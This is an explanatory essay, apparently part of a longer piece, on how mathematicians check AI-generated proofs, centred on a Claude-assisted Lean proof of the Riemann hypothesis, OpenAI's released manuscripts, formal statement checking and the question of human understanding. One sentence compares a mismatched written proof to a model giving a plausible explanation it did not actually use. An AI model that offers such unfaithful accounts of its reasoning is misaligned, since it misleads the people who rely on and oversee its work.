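In mathematics, a computer can check a proof without anyone understanding it. This became important in October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day. One had a sign error that invalidated its argument, and the other two depended on that manuscript. Of the 719 remaining main results, OpenAI listed 300 (42%) as formalised, meaning that a person or program had rewritten them so that a computer could check every step.

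One of the results was a special case of the Hodge conjecture. The conjecture is about which features of certain geometric spaces come from smaller pieces defined by polynomial equations. The result made research easier for Kim, a postdoctoral number theorist in London, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Russian by AiF and in Vedomosti's *FT* (2026). But he told the newspaper that he was not sure anyone understood the proof, even weeks later. Kim can use the theorem without understanding its proof, but if a theorem like this turned out to be wrong, results that relied on it could fail too, as happened with the three withdrawn manuscripts.

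On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is that the zeros of the zeta function (the points where it equals zero) all lie on the line where the real part is ½, apart from some well-understood exceptions. These zeros are closely connected with how the prime numbers are distributed.

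Alpöge released about 17 million lines of code and a four-page note instead of a conventional paper. The code is in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can*, he chose the approach, and Claude supplied key steps. He admitted in a footnote that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out and that his summary of them "might make zero sense".

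### Checking the steps

A small part of Lean called the kernel checks whether each step follows from basic axioms and earlier steps. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that the kernel works very differently from Claude, so using it to check Claude's work is not as circular as it may seem. Claude is a statistical model that can produce a convincing mistake, whereas the kernel applies fixed rules. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in the others.

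The day after the announcement, the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, its main library of definitions and theorems, declared "full confidence" that the proof was correct. ITHome's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026) reprints their joint statement, which the organisation that develops Lean endorsed. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same file, and several independent programs had checked that file. Two of these programs come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, assuming the usual axioms of set theory.

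According to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a public log kept by Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, still listed a repeat check by Lean's standard kernel as unfinished on 22 November, although the joint statement had already named that kernel among the successful checkers. None of the completed checks had found an error. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, later repeated the verification and found none either, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*.

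A successful check is only meaningful if the proof follows certain rules. The questions in the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* include whether the computer is checking the file that contains the main theorem and whether the proof uses only Lean's standard axioms. Someone who added the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom could "prove" it in one line.

Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs had unnoticed bugs at once. That is nearly right, but the programs could also have correctly checked a proof of the wrong statement.

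### Checking that the statement is the right one

Lean's kernel cannot check whether a formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Suppose someone mistakenly wrote the statement to cover only zeros with real part greater than 1. There are no such zeros, so the statement would be trivially true, and Lean would accept a proof of it.

In Mathlib's version, every point where the zeta function is zero must have real part ½, apart from the negative even numbers (−2, −4, −6 and so on) and the point 1. The negative even numbers are the well-understood exceptions. The point 1 needs special mention because the zeta function has no value there in ordinary mathematics, but Lean gives every function a value everywhere. A person has to know both the mathematics and Lean's conventions to see that this matches Riemann's hypothesis, but she has to read only a short statement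 and the definitions behind it rather than 17 million lines.

*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described a formal statement of the hypothesis more than a year before Alpöge's announcement, so nobody could have adjusted Mathlib's wording to suit his proof. After the announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities put the statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that his theorem was identical to it.

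For other results, experts had to check a statement after the model had finished. In October 2026 OpenAI announced progress on the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the equations behind much of particle physics. It asked five outside physicists to assess the result. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they confirmed that about a million lines of Lean corresponded to the first part of the problem. They said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page version of the proof in ordinary mathematical language. The physicists assessed what had been proved, and the computer checked that the proof was valid.

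The written proof can also differ from the formal one. In September OpenAI announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of liquids and gases, with a paper and a formal proof in Lean. The Indian Express reports that a later preprint disputed whether the two contained the same argument. If they do not, the theorem may still be true, but mathematicians who study the paper are learning an argument that Lean has not checked. The paper would then be unfaithful in almost the same sense as a model's explanation that gives a plausible reason the model did not use.

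### Understanding why the theorem holds

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a leading advocate of formal proof, accepts the limits of such checks. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes him on the Riemann hypothesis: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." A mathematician who knew why it was true could try the same method on other problems, or tell which assumptions the theorem needs.

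The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and argue that a proof has to be intelligible and give people insight. By that definition, 17 million lines that nobody has read are not a proof. Buzzard had made the opposite point in Live Science's *Proof by intimidation*, where he said that some papers have 20 authors who each understand one part, and nobody understands the whole. The comparison is limited, because someone understands each part of such a paper, whereas Alpöge's proof had parts that even he did not understand. The disagreement is largely about what the word "proof" means. Both sides can accept that the theorem is very probably true and that mathematicians still have to find out why.

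The length of the first version does not show how hard that will be. Alpöge said that a written version would fill more than 250,000 pages, then admitted that this was a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real figure as 60,000 and reports that Alpöge expects most of the material to be unnecessary. One precedent is a 49-page proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis, which was among OpenAI's October results. A few weeks later, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said he could summarise its argument in half a page, according to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*.

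Within days, a team in Zagreb led by Siniša Slijepčević used its own AI system, Aleph, to turn the Lean code for Alpöge's proof into an article. srednja.hr's *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a* describes it as apparently the first version written for human readers. Slijepčević says it also gives the proof a much clearer logical structure. Readers still need to check that the article follows the code, since an AI system helped write the article and the Lean checks do not cover it.

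Number theorists who find the article clear may still not understand the proof, and the chess study suggests a way to test whether they do. Alpöge's library also proves a version of the hypothesis for a larger family, the Dirichlet *L*-functions, but the proof does not automatically extend to broader classes of function. A reader who has understood the argument should be able to say which step fails for those broader classes, or to adapt the method to a smaller problem that the article doesn't discuss. Other mathematicians could check the answers, perhaps in Lean, even if they did not understand the original proof.

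Official recognition will take longer than the computer checks. Techno-Science reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute requires an eligible publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians before it considers awarding its $1 million prize for the Riemann hypothesis. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing* (2026) adds that the institute has not decided how rules written before such AI systems existed apply to Alpöge.

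### What can replace an expert's verdict

None of these methods removes the need for experts, but each gives them an easier task than judging the model's whole argument.

| Evidence | What the expert does | What a good result confirms | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Studies the model's examples, then solves new cases | People can use at least part of the idea | Whether the idea is correct, and whether they could state it |
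| New observation | Makes a prediction from the model's output and tests it | The prediction holds in the cases tested | Why it holds, and whether it holds elsewhere |
| Formal check | Confirms that the formal statement has the intended meaning | The statement follows from the axioms | Why it is true, and whether a written explanation matches the proof |

The methods can produce different results for the same claim. If AlphaZero had a bad habit, grandmasters could learn it perfectly and score well in the teaching test. An altered protein might stop working exactly as a latent predicts, even if nobody can say what the latent represents. Kim can rely on a theorem if its proof is correct, but he can't use its method elsewhere until someone explains it.

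Formal checks give the strongest guarantee, but they only apply to claims that someone can state exactly and derive from accepted assumptions. They can't establish that a drug prevents strokes, because every step in a model's calculation could be valid and the calculation could still start from a wrong assumption about the body. Doctors would need a clinical trial, and if the benefit takes ten years to appear, they will have to decide whether to trust the model long before the trial ends.
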